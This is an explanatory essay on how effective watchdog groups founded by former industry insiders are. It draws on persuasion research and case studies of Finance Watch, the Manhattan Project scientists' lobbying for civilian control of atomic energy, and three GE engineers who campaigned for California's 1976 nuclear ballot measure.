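# How effective are watchdog groups founded by former industry insiders?

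## What an insider adds to a watchdog, and how to judge its effect

A watchdog group monitors an industry from outside and presses for change in its conduct or rules. Consumer associations and environmental charities do this, as do smaller bodies that follow a single trade. Some of these groups were founded or are run by people who used to work in the industry they monitor. There have been such groups in nuclear power, aviation, gambling, banking, social media and artificial intelligence. The three engineers who resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in 1976 are an early and well-known example of such insiders.

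How much a watchdog group founded by a former industry insider achieves depends on what inside experience adds to the group and how much of any later reform the group caused. Supporters expect a lot of these groups because someone who has worked in an industry knows what to look for and is hard to dismiss as ignorant. Others suspect the founders of bearing a grudge or staying too close to old colleagues. Either view may be right about a given founder, but the group's effectiveness is a separate question.

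### What counts as a case

An industry insider is someone who gained knowledge outsiders lack by working in an industry or building its products. The relevant cases are watchdog groups that an insider founded or leads, including groups that other people started and hired an insider to run.

This leaves out the lone whistleblower, a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger learned about at work. Ninova-Solovykh, Wahl and Einwiller (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, make a similar distinction, noting that whistleblowers take their claims to the authorities and tend to act alone, while activists more often act together. A whistleblower succeeds if an inspector or a court acts on one disclosure, but a group has to raise money, hire people and take positions for years on matters its founder never saw first-hand. Many founders were whistleblowers first, and their groups should be judged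 on what they added after the disclosure.

It also leaves out self-regulators, the bodies that companies set up to write or police their own codes. Self-regulators are full of insiders and rarely short of information. Political scientist Lisa Kastner's *From Outsiders to Insiders* (2017) gives an example from European home loans, where the only EU-wide regime before the 2008 financial crisis was a voluntary code that lenders and consumer groups had signed in 2001. A rough test for doubtful cases is whether the companies could close the body down or rewrite its mandate. If they could, it belongs to the industry, even if its staff feel independent.

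### Knowledge, contacts and credibility

An insider may know how the product works, which records exist, and which of a company's excuses are nonsense. This technical knowledge is probably the least disputed asset an insider brings, but it goes out of date, since an engineer who left five years ago knows the systems the company used then.

An insider may also bring contacts. Former colleagues return calls, and someone who has dealt with a regulator on a company's behalf knows which official handles what. But friendships and shareholdings in the old firm are conflicts of interest, because they could bias the insider's judgment.

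A group without insiders can get much of both by hiring a consulting engineer or a lobbyist. Hiring does not so easily provide the credibility that is supposed to come from speaking against one's own side. Campaigners and journalists usually have this credibility in mind when they call a former insider a powerful critic. Psychologists have tested whether speaking against one's own side makes a person more credible, with mixed results.

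### Experiments on speaking against one's own side

In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams varied whether the speaker was a criminal or a prosecutor, and whether he argued for law enforcement to have more power or less. The criminal was very persuasive when he argued for more power, which was against his own interest. Textbooks such as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8* now describe the experiment.

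Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) attribute results like this one to listeners' expectations. Listeners expect a politician to sound pro-environment to environmentalists, because votes depend on it. If the politician tells that audience something unwelcome, they infer that the facts must have outweighed self-interest. They rate the speaker as more trustworthy and the message as more valid.

An engineer who gives up a salary to criticise her employer fits this pattern well. She fits it less well once she runs a group whose donors pay her to criticise the industry, because criticism then serves her own interest, and a company spokesman can point that out. If the 1966 mechanism fully explains an insider's credibility, that credibility should be highest on the day she resigns and decline from there.

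A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether converts persuade through credibility at all. Mark Lynas is a British environmentalist who campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops, changed his mind, and said so in a talk at the Oxford Farming Conference in 2013. For *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues cut that talk into three videos and randomly assigned 727 American adults to watch one of them in the spring of 2017. In the first (90 seconds), Lynas argued for GM crops. In the second (83 seconds), he described his former beliefs, called them myths, and gave his present view. In the third (195 seconds), he also explained how he changed his mind. He had noticed that he accepted the science on climate change but rejected it on crops, and went back to the literature.

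Viewers then reported their attitudes to GM food, rated Lynas on honesty, expertise and similar traits, and rated the strength of his arguments. Compared with plain advocacy, both conversion videos raised the perceived strength of the arguments by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. That increase shifted attitudes to GM food by about 0.15 points on the attitude scale, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Changes in Lynas's perceived credibility shifted attitudes by only about 0.01 points. The full story of his conversion worked no better than a bare mention of it. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Can a critic who becomes a believer sway others*, Benjamin Lyons, the study's first author, said viewers find it more convincing when Lynas presents his old beliefs and then refutes them than when he makes a direct pitch.

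This finding calls for caution because viewers answered the attitude questions before they rated the arguments, so some may have rated the arguments highly because they had already warmed to GM food. More than half of those who saw the plain advocacy video (54%) also believed that Lynas had changed his mind, which makes the comparison less clear. Older work also points the other way. Lyons and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by Dutton, in which listeners trusted "maverick" speakers who had broken with their organisation more than speakers who repeated its official position. They also cite a 1975 experiment by Levine and Valle, in which a reformed alcoholic made a better impression than a lifelong teetotaller when each spoke against drinking.

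The biggest difficulty in applying this result to watchdogs is that Lynas went from campaigning against a technology to supporting it, while a former insider who founds a watchdog usually goes from working on a product to warning about it. The researchers caution that a shift from favouring something to opposing it might work differently. Also, only about 19% of their participants called the subject very or extremely important. Still, the result suggests a simple lesson for insiders, which is to explain what they used to believe and why it was wrong rather than rely on having left.

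Ninova-Solovykh and colleagues tested something closer to the industrial case. In February 2024 they recruited 303 American adults online, asked them to imagine being regular customers of a fictitious retailer, and analysed the answers of 279. Each participant read about a protest over climate policy at the retailer's headquarters. The protesters were either employees or activists, and their language was either peaceful or aggressive. Participants judged the employees more legitimate than the activists, and the aggressive activists the least legitimate of the four groups. People who thought the protest legitimate had a worse opinion of the company and were more willing to speak badly of it.

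The employees in this experiment still had their jobs. The researchers reasoned that the public would respect employees for knowing the company, for staying loyal while disagreeing with it, and for risking their jobs. A founder who has left still has the knowledge, but their loyalty is in doubt and they no longer have a job there to risk. It is unclear how much of the employees' advantage would remain if they resigned.

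The audience matters too. *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004), from the University of Queensland, summarises the psychologist Matthew Hornsey's research on criticism aimed at a group, as opposed to persuasion of bystanders. Australians took criticism of Australia much better from other Australians than from foreigners. Foreigners who had lived and worked there for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. Hornsey found the same reaction among Queenslanders, Muslims and university students, and named it the intergroup sensitivity effect. If people in an industry react the same way, they will listen to critics they see as one of them, and deep knowledge of the industry will not be enough to win a hearing. They may stop seeing a former employee as one of them quite soon after that person leaves.

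This may be why people who advise on persuasion tell converts not to attack their old group too hard. Columbia Business School's *Former Skeptics Can Be Your Best Spokespeople* (2016) says that converts who "bash their own group too much" lose credibility, and that they should keep some of their original identity. Eric Johnson, a marketing professor there, gives the example of a Republican who rejects one candidate as not a real Republican. An insider could similarly say that good engineers do not work this way. The advice is plausible and fits Hornsey's results, but it is expert opinion from an election season, and the page cites no experiment to support it. In the DailyGoods experiment, harsh language hurt the outsiders most, and employees who used it still did better than aggressive activists. The evidence that harshness hurts the speaker is therefore good for outsiders and much weaker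 for insiders, and a founder who has left the industry is somewhere between the two.

### A four-step yardstick

At least four steps separate persuading an audience in an experiment from changing an industry, and groups often claim success at one of the early ones. For each step, the table gives a question to ask about the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened without the group.

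| Step | What counts as reaching it | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Journalists, politicians or the public discuss the problem and draw on the group's account of it | Would an accident, a scandal or another campaigner have brought the same attention? |
| A place on the agenda | An official body opens an inquiry, a consultation, a bill or a ballot on the problem | Was the item already on its way before the group took it up? |
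| A changed rule | A law, a regulation or a binding company policy contains something the group asked for | Who else asked for it, and did anyone more powerful want it too? |
| Changed conduct | Companies behave differently in a way that somebody can measure | Would cost, new technology or some other rule have changed their behaviour anyway? |

The steps do not always come in order. A company may change a practice to avoid a law, and a law may pass without changing conduct. Generally, the later steps matter more and are harder to attribute to one group.

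Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, but some kinds of evidence help. Dates are the simplest, because a group cannot have caused a proposal that officials drafted before the group existed. An unusual detail in the final rule that only the group had asked for is better evidence than a broad outcome that many others also wanted. Testimony from opponents is useful when it goes against their interest, as when a lobbyist admits to having lost. Sometimes it is also possible to compare the case with a neighbouring country or similar industry that has the same problem but no such group.

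Famous cases will overstate success, however it is measured. A group that folded after two years without result leaves no memoir or documentary, so the well-known groups are mostly winners. Fame also goes to groups that were around when a disaster had already made reform likely, and much of the record comes from founders and staff with donors to satisfy. Academic research can have the opposite bias. Kastner argues that scholars who assumed banks had captured the reforms after 2008 neglected the reforms that banks lost. A handful of known cases therefore cannot give a success rate, but it can show how groups got results and where they got stuck.

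### The yardstick applied to Finance Watch

Finance Watch, a Brussels group that lobbies on financial regulation, is a good first test because Kastner has followed both wins and losses on its side of the argument. It grew out of a call for a body to counter the industry's lobbying, signed in June 2010 by 22 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who worked on financial law. Greens/EFA's *Call for civil society financial lobbying* records that the Green MEP Pascal Canfin started the call and that the signatories came from nine countries and five of the Parliament's seven political groups. They disagreed on what the rules should be, but they shared the complaint that nobody outside the financial industry had the expertise to contradict it. On labour law they could hear from unions as well as employers, and on the environment from expert charities as well as business.

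The group was small when it opened in June 2011, with Thierry Philipponnat, a former banker, as its first secretary general. *EU mortgage reforms and the shifting power of civil society* (Kastner, 2017) reports that it spent €330,000 on communications, meetings and research in its first 18 months. This was only part of its budget, and works out at about €220,000 a year. Deutsche Bank alone spent about nine times as much, €1.99 million, on lobbying over EU financial reforms in 2012. More than 700 financial organisations lobbied on the reforms, against about 150 from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, counted seven times as many encounters with EU institutions by the industry's representatives as by charities, trade unions and consumer organisations combined.

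Kastner interviewed more than 70 lobbyists, campaigners and officials between 2011 and 2013 and followed three reforms from proposal to law.

The first concerned new European supervisors for banks, insurers and markets. Consumer groups wanted a separate consumer agency like the American one but did not get it. The new supervisors had a limited consumer mandate, few staff and no power to bind national regulators on consumer protection, though the Green MEP Sven Giegold did secure a power to ban harmful products. The British, French and German governments were reluctant to hand over authority, and Kastner concludes that campaigners have little or no effect when key member states oppose them. Only 12 consumer groups and unions had answered the official consultation, about 13% of the responses.

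Campaigners did better on the Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014, where they and their allies made up about 30% of those consulted. Banks argued that the mortgage crisis was an American problem and that Europe needed no new law, but they lost that argument. Consumer groups gained a general right to repay loans early and a ban on tying, the practice of making a loan conditional on buying other products. The Commission's draft had not included the ban. Lenders won a compensation fee for early repayment and blocked a duty to refuse loans to people who could not afford them.

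The third reform, also from 2014, was a regulation that requires firms to give small investors a short, plain document on the risks and costs of certain products. The campaigners had the most success with this reform, partly because the industry was divided. Fund managers wanted the same rules to apply to rival products, British and Dutch insurers wanted to compete on equal terms, and French and German insurers resisted.

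Kastner draws the conditions for success from the three outcomes. The crisis had weakened the banks and made politicians receptive. The campaigners formed coalitions, brought expertise and exploited splits in the industry. They also had allies in office, including Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible, and the MEPs who steered the bills through Parliament. In December 2013, Barnier's department told its staff to stop meeting bankers for a time.

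Finance Watch opened too late to deserve much of the credit it might claim, or some of the blame. The new supervisors were at work by January 2011, five months before the group opened, so it was not responsible for that defeat. In March 2011, also before the group opened, the Commission published its mortgage proposal, and the demands that Kastner traces into it came mainly from older consumer bodies such as BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The investor document is therefore the fair test of the group's effect.

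The group can claim little credit for public attention to financial reform. *Partners in advocacy for financial reforms* (Kastner, 2016) cites a survey from August and September 2010 in which 70% of Europeans already supported stricter financial rules, and consumer protection reforms in Brussels never drew a wide public. The group's staff had detailed talks with Commission officials before the proposal came out in July 2012, but the Commission produced more than 40 financial measures after the crisis and would very likely have put this one on its agenda without the group.

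The good evidence is about the changed rule. Finance Watch staff met MEPs working on the bill in the autumn of 2012. By December, all their recommendations were either in the draft by the lead MEP, Pervenche Bères, or proposed as amendments by her colleagues. In 2013 they circulated mock-ups of the document to show that their version could work. The final law had a wider scope than the Commission had proposed, a warning label for certain products and fuller disclosure of advisers' fees. The scope might have widened without Finance Watch, since the fund industry also wanted this, and pension funds still got their exemption. The warning label seems more likely to be the group's own work, because Sharon Bowles, who chaired the Parliament's economic committee, added the label that Finance Watch had suggested. But other consumer groups also campaigned for it, and Kastner grants that it is difficult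 to show that such groups had an independent effect.

The record does not separate the effect of Philipponnat's banking past from that of the work of the analysts around him. The MEPs used the group's technical knowledge, in the form of amendments and specimen documents they could put straight into a bill. They had asked for a source of expertise and supported the group from the start, so it had little need to win credibility with them.

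The evidence does not show whether the industry's conduct changed. Kastner's study stops when the reforms became law and leaves their implementation to later research. Finance Watch claimed only that the rule could help reduce mis-selling. The conditions that had favoured the group were already passing by then. Public attention to the reforms faded during 2013 and 2014, and in 2016 the Commission announced that it would curb funding for a users' panel that had advised it on financial services. Kastner calls the period a temporary setback for the industry, part of the usual cycle of boom and bust.

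## The Manhattan Project scientists who lobbied for civilian control, 1945–46

Eight weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government sent Congress a bill on the future of atomic energy and wanted it passed quickly. This gave little time to respond to the scientists who had built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that the Army ran under General Leslie Groves. They wanted civilians, not soldiers, to control atomic energy in peacetime, and they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists to press for it. The group soon renamed itself the Federation of American Scientists and still exists.

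Alice Kimball Smith wrote the standard history of the movement, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965). Katherine Drueding's undergraduate thesis, *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), retells much of it and is more critical of the people involved.

Some project scientists had tried to influence policy privately during the war. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to prevent an arms race. They dismissed the idea. In June 1945 James Franck and colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a report with a similar aim, which also had little effect. Secrecy rules kept both appeals from the public until after the bombings. Scientists then formed associations at Chicago, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Los Alamos in New Mexico, but for two months they said little in public, at the War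 Department's request.

### The May-Johnson bill

The War Department drafted the bill that ended this silence. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945, with President Truman's support. The bill would have created a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run it day to day. The commission would have controlled all ores, plants, patents and technical information, as well as nuclear fission research at any scale. It could have made any information secret. Breaking its rules could have meant ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, or thirty years and $300,000 for someone who meant to harm the country.

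The bill allowed, but did not require, military officers to hold the two top posts, and the president would choose the people who held them and could dismiss them. The scientists still expected military control. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago, wrote that people there foresaw an army man as administrator and a navy man as deputy, with commissioners too busy elsewhere to check them. The scientists also objected that the bill hardly mentioned peaceful uses and made no allowance for a future international agreement. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge said that a foreign scientist who read the bill would conclude that the Americans were getting ready to bomb his country.

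May's committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and only supporters of the bill testified, including Groves and the secretary of war. That day the physicist Leo Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago, and the scientists there met the same evening.

The government also had the support of famous insiders. On 11 October J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence signed a telegram supporting the bill. All three sat on the panel that advised the government on the bomb. Anderson wrote of the panel, "I believe that these worthy men were duped." Oppenheimer soon told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill", though he still wanted it passed. Many at Los Alamos trusted him. During the war he had insisted that cleared scientists there be allowed to discuss their work with one another. Opposition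 was strongest at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the Army had kept teams apart.

Protests from the laboratories led to a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard and Anderson spoke against the bill. Arthur Compton, the only member of the panel who had not signed the telegram, criticised the bill's secrecy rules.

### A small office and a lot of visits

By 31 October, people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation. It had a small office and one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Most of its 23 delegates that November were about thirty years old. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon were among its few well-known leaders, while Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence stayed out. The Federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*.

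The Federation lobbied mainly by talking to politicians in person. The science writer Daniel Garisto reports that the four main project sites agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week. Members also telephoned, sent telegrams, wrote for newspapers and asked supporters to write to Congress. According to the Nuclear Museum, a law professor, Edward Levi, helped them in Chicago. In November the Federation and eleven civic groups set up the National Committee on Atomic Information, which sent speakers to churches, unions and the League of Women Voters. By the following June, the committee had sold 30,000 copies of one leaflet.

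The scientists had a lot to gain by defeating the May-Johnson bill, which threatened their freedom to publish and to choose their research. In the 1966 persuasion experiment, by contrast, the criminal argued against his own interest. Senators probably listened to the scientists because they knew how the bomb worked and hardly anyone else in Washington did.

### McMahon's bill and the spy scare

May's committee softened the bill in late October, but the protests continued. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg used a parliamentary manoeuvre to delay it, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*. Truman's aide John Snyder sent him an analysis of the bill's faults, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. Meanwhile, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut had become chairman of a special committee on atomic energy. Condon advised the committee, and scientists taught its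 members physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill, and Drueding sees the Chicago group's clear influence in it.

The table compares the two bills with the Act that Congress finally passed.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Part-time commission; full-time administrator and deputy, who may be officers | Five full-time civilian commissioners | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
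| Formal military role | Possible control of the two top posts | None | A liaison committee on military uses |
| Atomic information | Secret if the commission says so | Open unless the commission restricts it | Secret unless the commission releases it |
| Heaviest penalty for leaks | 30 years in prison and a $300,000 fine | No more than under the existing Espionage Act | Death |

Hearings on McMahon's bill began in January and went well at first. Truman publicly endorsed a civilian commission on 31 January. Groves objected to the weak security rules and to civilian custody of the bombs, and James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, wanted a formal link with the military.

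On 16 February, news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing secrets to the Soviet Union, including information about the bomb. Letters to Congress in support of the bill almost stopped. Groves said that Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" had given away more in four weeks than had leaked during the whole war.

On 12 March Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a military board with the right to examine everything that came before the commission. In response, Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington and met General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, who favoured limits on military power over atomic energy. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment so that the board would deal only with military uses. The committee accepted it on 2 April.

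That month the committee also renamed the "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and reversed its meaning. Federation leaders decided to accept the compromise and press for a quick vote. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June.

The legislation met more opposition in the House, where the Military Affairs Committee wanted two military men on the commission and Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to stall the bill with claims of subversion at Oak Ridge. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments. The Federation then lobbied the House and Senate members negotiating the final text, who removed the military commissioners but kept the death penalty for intentional leaks and wide powers for the FBI. Both houses approved this text on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from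 the Army on 1 January 1947.

### How much the scientists caused

Officials were drafting an atomic energy law before Hiroshima, so the scientists did not put the issue on the agenda. Their strongest claim to influence is the defeat of the May-Johnson bill. The president, the War Department and most of the government's scientific advisers supported it, and the committee chairman thought one day of hearings was enough. The second hearing, the softer House version and Truman's change of mind all came after scientists at the laboratories protested. Without them, Congress would probably have passed something close to the original bill. They still needed Vandenberg to delay it and Truman to drop it. The bill would have allowed but not required military officers to run atomic energy, so the result might have been much like civilian control, depending on whom presidents appointed.

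The scientists have a weaker claim to credit for the McMahon Act itself. McMahon wanted a law of his own, Truman publicly backed civilian control, and on 14 February even the secretary of war testified for it. After the spy scare cut off public support, Eisenhower's help mattered more than anything the Federation could publish, because a general who wanted less power for the military was hard to accuse of self-interest. But Hogness had to seek Eisenhower out, which is a fair example of what an insider's contacts can do.

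The details of the Act also count against the scientists' effectiveness. Many people wanted civilian control, but open information was much more the scientists' own demand, and they lost on it. The heaviest penalty in the final Act was harsher than any in the bill they had defeated. Civilian custody of the weapons did not last either. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the commission held almost all the bombs under Truman, but that the military obtained nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward.

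The historian Donald Strickland, in *Scientists in Politics* (1968), called the campaign perhaps the only sustained, organised political activity by scientists as such in world history. That leaves open how much it achieved. In 1948, a legal scholar quoted by the National WWII Museum called the scientists "a major political factor" in the legislation. This was probably Byron Miller (1948), in *A Law Is Passed*, an article on the Act. AIP's catalogue entry for the *Byron S. Miller papers* lists drafts of legislation, so he may have been praising a campaign he had helped. Drueding also counts both bills as victories for the scientists, but she notes that later writers have often been indifferent or critical, perhaps because the scientists cared most about international control.

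### Arguing in public under secrecy rules

Project scientists could not lawfully describe much of what they knew. The Army had partly solved this problem by publishing an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, within weeks of the bombings. Its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, later explained that the people in charge of secrecy thought too many people knew too much for complete secrecy to work, so they preferred to release a fair amount officially and forbid the rest. Groves wrote in the foreword that the report marked what people could say freely, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Restricted Data (2017). The report had large gaps, and *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, points out that it barely mentioned plutonium chemistry.

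The scientists could argue their case with very little of the information the Army still kept secret. Whether officers should run a commission is a question about government, which people can argue without knowing bomb designs. In their leaflet, the scientists claimed that there could be no secret, that there could be no defence, and that there must be world control. The first claim was a general point about science, since physicists in other countries could discover the same facts.

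Where policy did depend on secret knowledge, the scientists worked through official channels. In November 1945 Federation scientists began studying whether inspectors could detect bomb production, and in January the War Department gave the work to a committee that included several of them. Urey sat on the committee that advised Groves on what to declassify. TIME's *The Atomic Age*, a report from the period, says, however, that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

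The Act then replaced the wartime rules with a broader legal category called "restricted data". It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. All of this was secret until the commission released it. Nondisclosure agreements, which limit many former employees of AI companies, bind only the people who sign them, but the 1946 rule could apply to someone who had never worked for the government. According to a Physics World review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, the rule could be read to mean that such information is "born secret", whoever discovers it. Under that reading, a physicist could in principle break the law with their own idea.

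Wellerstein calls the provision draconian in Restricted Data (2013). The scientists had hoped to end wartime secrecy but helped to pass a law that made much of it permanent. Many officials even thought that a Federation questionnaire on security clearances broke the security laws by asking scientists how much classified work they did.

### The failure of international control

Most of the movement saw the domestic law as a step towards an international agreement to prevent an arms race, but they had little success in securing one. Oppenheimer got a private meeting with Truman on 25 October 1945 and told him he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist".

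Oppenheimer had more influence as chief scientist to a State Department advisory board. The board adopted his plan for an international authority to control all atomic energy, from mines to power stations, and the Federation promoted it enthusiastically. But the day before the State Department received the plan in March 1946, Truman and his secretary of state chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations. Baruch added a demand that no country be able to veto penalties for violations. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused, and on 19 June he proposed that all countries destroy their bombs within three months. According to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, the Soviets objected that Baruch's plan would stop their programme while leaving the United States ahead.

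A technical committee with members from both sides agreed in September that control was scientifically possible. The political negotiations made no progress, and by March 1947 the scientists had almost given up. The talks ended in formal deadlock in 1948.

The Federation also tried advertising. In February 1946 its chairman, William Higinbotham, asked the War Advertising Council, which organised public-service campaigns, to help it make the case for international control. In an October 1945 poll, only 17% of Americans had wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the UN Security Council. The radio messages, broadcast from late summer on popular programmes including Bob Hope's, told people to inform themselves but not how they could help bring about international control. The scientists disagreed among themselves about the message and could not raise enough money for a pamphlet to go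 with it, although Albert Einstein lent his name to a $1 million appeal.

Wendy Melillo argues in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* that this failure contributed to the arms race. Her criticism of the messages is convincing, but the timing weakens her larger claim. Gromyko had rejected Baruch's terms before the first message went out, and American listeners had no influence over him. Similarly, Kastner found that campaigners in Brussels achieved little when key governments opposed them.

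### Surveillance and decline

The spy scare outlasted the fight over the Act. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. It denied that politics was the reason, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it wanted to remove any possible communist influence. From 1947 scientists with left-wing connections had trouble getting the security clearances their work required. The House Un-American Activities Committee accused Condon of associating with spies but never proved it, and he spent years under suspicion. Movement groups began telling members to separate their political opinions from scientific facts, as Compton had wanted in 1945. Money also ran short, and by 1950 the wider movement had more or less stopped.

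A writer at FAS, as the Federation now calls itself, later went through FBI files that the historian Jessica Wang had collected and found informants' reports on the Federation's open meetings. The Navy had sent one of its own scientists, apparently against his will, to join the San Francisco chapter and report back. Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the Federation's newsletter opposed the government on several points, and asked whether the attorney general had considered listing the group as subversive. The FBI had already investigated and found no evidence that communists dominated the Federation.

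The government eventually accepted many of the Federation's recommendations on security clearances. By 1969 the Federation had a budget of about $7,000 a year and relied mostly on volunteers. It did not begin to depend on professional staff until the mid-1980s.

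## Three General Electric engineers and California's nuclear vote, 1976

The civilian commission that the Manhattan Project scientists had fought for came to both promote and regulate nuclear power. From 1954 it licensed private companies to build reactors, and in 1974 Congress broke it up and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 2 February 1976 three engineers resigned together from General Electric (GE), one of the main reactor manufacturers, and began campaigning for a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power in California.

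The three engineers were middle managers in GE's nuclear division at San Jose. Dale Bridenbaugh, 44, headed an industry group that reviewed containments, the structures that should keep radiation in if a reactor fails. Richard Hubbard, 38, had designed control rooms and dealt with government regulators. Gregory Minor, also 38, was responsible for designing many safety and control systems. Castleman (1976) reports in *Proposition 15* that Minor earned $30,000 a year after sixteen years with the company.

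In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) wrote that reactors and waste storage were unsafe and that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage. He feared that the industry would use up the world's uranium and turn to plutonium, which terrorists could make into weapons. He also accused the industry of trying to "confuse and whitewash the issues" in its campaign against the ballot measure. That September, a student newspaper in New Zealand printed the letter with a list of meetings in Wellington.

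Minor said he was shaken by a March 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, an Alabama nuclear plant whose controls he had worked on. A worker looking for leaks with a candle had set electrical cables on fire. The plans called for backups to the essential systems, but the builders had run all the wires through one tunnel, Minor's son Mark told Guernica magazine. The three engineers later told a congressional committee that the fire had nearly caused a meltdown.

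### A planned resignation

In December 1975 the engineers decided to leave, but they waited until February. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, they knew their departure could help the anti-nuclear cause, and they worked with James Burch to plan it and stage the announcement for the greatest effect. Burch was president of Project Survival, a citizens' group campaigning for the measure. He and the engineers all belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian organisation that taught reverence for life and better human relationships. Bridenbaugh conceded that its classes and discussions might have "sensitized" him and the others to the dangers of nuclear plants.

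GE said the three had never told management of "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". The engineers said they had raised their doubts with their superiors. Both accounts could be true. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, an anti-nuclear group that worked with Bridenbaugh for years, says in its *In Memoriam* for him that he had tried to get GE, the NRC and the plants' operators to deal with one containment problem. GE could have heard that complaint without considering it a broad concern about nuclear power.

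The coordination probably hurt their credibility a little. Some scientists suggested to Time that the timing was political, and the men's links to Burch gave them reason to think so. But the magazine, which was sympathetic to nuclear power, reported that nobody doubted the men's sincerity and expected their defection to impress the public. The men had also given up a great deal, which the persuasion experiments suggest should help a speaker. Minor had three children and no prospect of another job in the industry, and was ready to become an electrician.

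A bigger weakness was that, although their status as insiders got them attention, they gave the press no new arguments. Many critics without their experience were already talking about waste, sabotage and plutonium. Bridenbaugh knew about the containment problem, which few outsiders could have known about, but neither Minor's letter nor Time's report of the resignations describes it.

GE could also answer the three engineers with other insiders, and it pointed out that hundreds of people in the industry believed engineers could design safe reactors. That spring the *California Scientists' and Engineers Statement on Proposition 15* opposed the measure as bad for the state and the country. This must have looked like a disagreement among experts to voters with no technical training.

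### The vote and the law passed six days earlier

Proposition 15, which supporters called a safeguards measure and opponents called a shutdown, would have restricted nuclear plants unless two conditions were met. Congress had to lift the $560 million limit on the industry's liability for an accident, so that victims could get full compensation, and two-thirds of each house of the California legislature had to find that the plants' safety systems worked and that the waste could be stored safely. Otherwise, existing plants would have had to cut their output to 60% of capacity, and then by a further 10% a year. In the strictest case, construction of new plants would have stopped after June 1979 and nuclear power in the state would have ended by June 1987.

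*Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), in the Environmental Law Reporter, puts the opponents' funds at $7 million and the supporters' at $1 million. In April, the state's supreme court struck down limits on campaign spending, and the federal agency that promoted nuclear power shipped nearly 80,000 pamphlets to California.

On 8 June voters rejected the measure by two to one. A February poll had shown the public in favour of nuclear power by more than three to one. The smaller margin in June does not mean the engineers changed many minds, because someone could support nuclear power in general and still want tighter rules.

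Six days before the vote, the legislature had passed three bills of its own. One barred new reactors until the federal government approved a technology for reprocessing used fuel, another barred them until it approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. Plants already running or largely built were exempt. Since reprocessing was many years off, the package could work as a ban on new plants.

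### Whether the campaign produced the law

The Committee to Bridge the Gap says that the campaign for the ballot measure "resulted in" the law on waste. Voters rejected the measure, so this can only mean that it pushed the legislature to act. There is good evidence that it did. The bills came from an Assembly committee whose report was subtitled *A Policy Analysis of Proposition 15 and its Alternatives*, and in 1983 US Supreme Court Justice Byron White described Proposition 15 as the initiative out of which the waste law arose. Without the measure, California would probably not have passed these bills in June 1976.

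The three engineers deserve much less of the credit. When they resigned, the measure was already on the ballot and Project Survival was campaigning for it. Their publicity may have made lawmakers more worried that it would pass, but a proposal with enough support to reach the ballot would have worried them anyway. The bills may also have hurt the engineers' campaign by giving undecided voters a milder choice.

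The legislature's reasons also differed from the engineers'. The Assembly committee called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Without a permanent disposal site, used fuel would pile up until plants had to pay unpredictable costs or shut down.

Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, challenged the law in 1978, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. The Supreme Court's judgment, published by FindLaw, left all questions of nuclear safety to the federal government but allowed states to refuse new plants on economic grounds. The Court upheld California's ban because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic. A state could not stop construction over safety concerns while it waited for the federal government to settle them. On that reasoning, much of Proposition 15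 would probably have been unlawful, so its defeat may have left its supporters with a more durable law.

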